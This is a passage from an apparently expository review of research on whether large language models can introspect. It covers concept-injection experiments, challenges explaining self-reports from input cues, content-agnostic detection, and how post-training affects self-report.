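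*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues that doesn't fit that explanation. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features in a decision, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have learned them from earlier text. The reports may still come from stored knowledge about the model's habits, much as a person may know that she tends to take risks without observing herself decide. That would be self-knowledge about lasting tendencies, but not necessarily about what the model is doing at the moment.

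### Noticing an inserted concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested knowledge of a current internal state by changing the state directly. To represent a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's internal activity as it was about to answer "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activity for other words. The difference is a list of numbers, v, which Lindsey added to the activity h at one layer during a new conversation:

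new activity = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and injection strength. A success required the model to report an injection before mentioning the concept, so that it could not infer the answer from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one. Injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so they were not simply making it agree.

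Most attempts failed. In one, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean". The model denied detecting anything but then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed," so the concept had influenced its words despite the denial.

Lindsey requires a self-report to be accurate and to depend on the internal state it describes, without that dependence running through the model's written output. The successful trials meet these three conditions. Lindsey also requires the model to represent the state as its own, so that it recognises a thought about the ocean rather than just having an urge to say "ocean". Lindsey acknowledges that the evidence for this is only indirect. Asking a yes-or-no question helps, because an urge to say "ocean" doesn't by itself produce a "yes".

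### Explanations from the input

Singh and colleagues challenge two kinds of evidence for introspection. One comes from experiments in which Ji-An and colleagues labelled sentences according to a model's internal activity, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. Because the labels came from internal activity, correct answers seemed to require access to it.

To test this, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the sentences' initial embeddings, before any layer had processed them. The classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. When the researchers used an arbitrary pattern of internal activity unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have achieved by always guessing the most common label.

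In a similar experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models to predict how strongly they held competing beliefs, such as that the capital of France is Paris or Rome. The labels fell into three groups. For one set of labels, Gemma 3 27B was right 48 percent of the time, while a classifier given only the initial embeddings of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57 percent of the time. These results show that the tests didn't require models to have access to their beliefs, though they don't prove that the models lacked it.

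Aoki and colleagues applied the same reasoning to whether models can control their internal states. They had a model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score calculated from its internal activity. Because the sentence was fixed, the model could not raise the score by writing something different. In one test, the activity moved in the same direction whether the score rewarded that change, penalised it or was random. Across all the tests, the effects of the feedback were small and inconsistent. This is evidence about control, which a model could lack even if it could report its states.

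Singh and colleagues also challenge Lindsey's experiment. An injection makes a model's state unusual, so a model that only noticed something unusual would give the same answers as one that detected tampering. They therefore added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without altering its internal activity directly. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both detected real injections, often reported these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered a separate answer for altered input, the models still couldn't tell altered prompts from injections. Llama mostly chose internal tampering, and Qwen mostly reported no intervention.

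This undermines the claim that the models recognise tampering as tampering. It does less to undermine the claim that they have some knowledge of their states. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a system could know what is in its state without knowing how it got there. Lindsey also reports that Claude models could name an injected word while correctly copying out an unrelated sentence, so they could keep the injected concept separate from the text. But that task did not require them to judge whether an unusual state had an internal or external source.

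Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its own states as well as using them. By this standard, the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues propose would count as privileged access but not as introspection in the strong sense. The gap between describing and doing raises the more modest question of whether a report changes with the state behind the behaviour and describes that state accurately.

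### Detecting a change without knowing its content

Even when a model detects an injection, its report of what was injected may be wrong. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected the injection in 3.6 to 53.9 percent of its coherent responses but named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, where there was none.

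When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most frequent wrong guess. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the concept, those guesses should have been related to it instead. Qwen also gave "apple" a probability of 97 percent when asked just to name a word, much as GPT-4o chose 42 when asked for a random number.

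Lederman and Mahowald then put the injected word into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply. At every layer, this improved the models' naming of the word more than their detection of the injection, which suggests that naming and detection rely on different processes. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this with an account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people sense something real but invent an explanation of it.

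Even the detection depended partly on the wording. At many layers, Qwen claimed that another model had received an injection as often as it claimed to have received one itself. At one setting where it clearly made the claim more often about itself than about another model, it still said in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. Injections therefore made it more likely to agree with strange claims, although this did not explain all of its detections.

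If this account is right, the ability would do little to close the gap between describing and doing. A model would need access to the content of its states to explain why it always answers A, or to report which method it used to add two numbers.

### Replies to the challenges

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, offer some evidence that models can identify a concept injected into them. They injected one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the start of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it. The model had to pick the concept's number from a shuffled list, so a stronger tendency to say the word would not have been enough. With the most favourable prompt, the choice read from a layer near the end of the network was correct 99.9 percent of the time for "programming" and 89 percent for "death", but never for "cats"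 or "bread".

They accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that this may show only that the injection's effect persists, not that the model recognises it. They also leave open whether their model could distinguish injections from altered input, and do not claim to have shown the stronger kind of introspection that Singh and colleagues require.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, reply that detecting an unusual state can count as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and doesn't just translate it into words. They gave three smaller models a list of ten words, injected a concept at one word, and asked for that word's position. On average, the models chose the right position 44 to 66 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

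The models did not reliably choose the concept's position when its name was added to the list without an injection. This is some evidence that they were not just responding to unusual text, though one odd word is a much weaker disturbance than an instruction to be obsessed. The accuracy is also inflated, because Zou and colleagues selected the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. In one version with shuffled labels, Llama correctly reported no injection in only 13 percent of the trials without one.

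They also found that the models used one group of attention heads (the parallel units that make up each layer's attention) to report that a change had occurred and a separate group to report where. When they restored the first group's normal output, the models largely stopped reporting a position. This links the report causally to the internal change, but identifying where a change occurred is different from identifying what it was.

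### Information that does not reach the report

A model's network may contain information that its answer leaves out, and the answer depends heavily on how the researcher asks. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked their model about an injection, the probability of a "yes" was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. After they added a document explaining how such introspection might work, the probability was 0.8 percent without an injection and 39.9 percent with one. The internal signal was strongest a few layers before the end of the network and then weakened sharply. But the same document reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

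Post-training affects both how well models can report on themselves and how readily they do so. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the base version of Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injection in about 40 percent of trials, whether or not there was one. Lindsey also found no useful detection in base models. In OLMo-3.1-32B, fine-tuning on example answers did not produce the ability to detect injections, but preference training did. In the sampling experiments, however, preference training made OLMo-2 follow its target distributions less closely.

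Post-training also seems to teach models to deny having internal states. When the researchers suppressed the internal pattern behind Gemma's refusals, the rate at which it detected injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false reports rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. The unmodified model had missed many injections that its network could detect, so its "no" was poor evidence that nothing had been injected.
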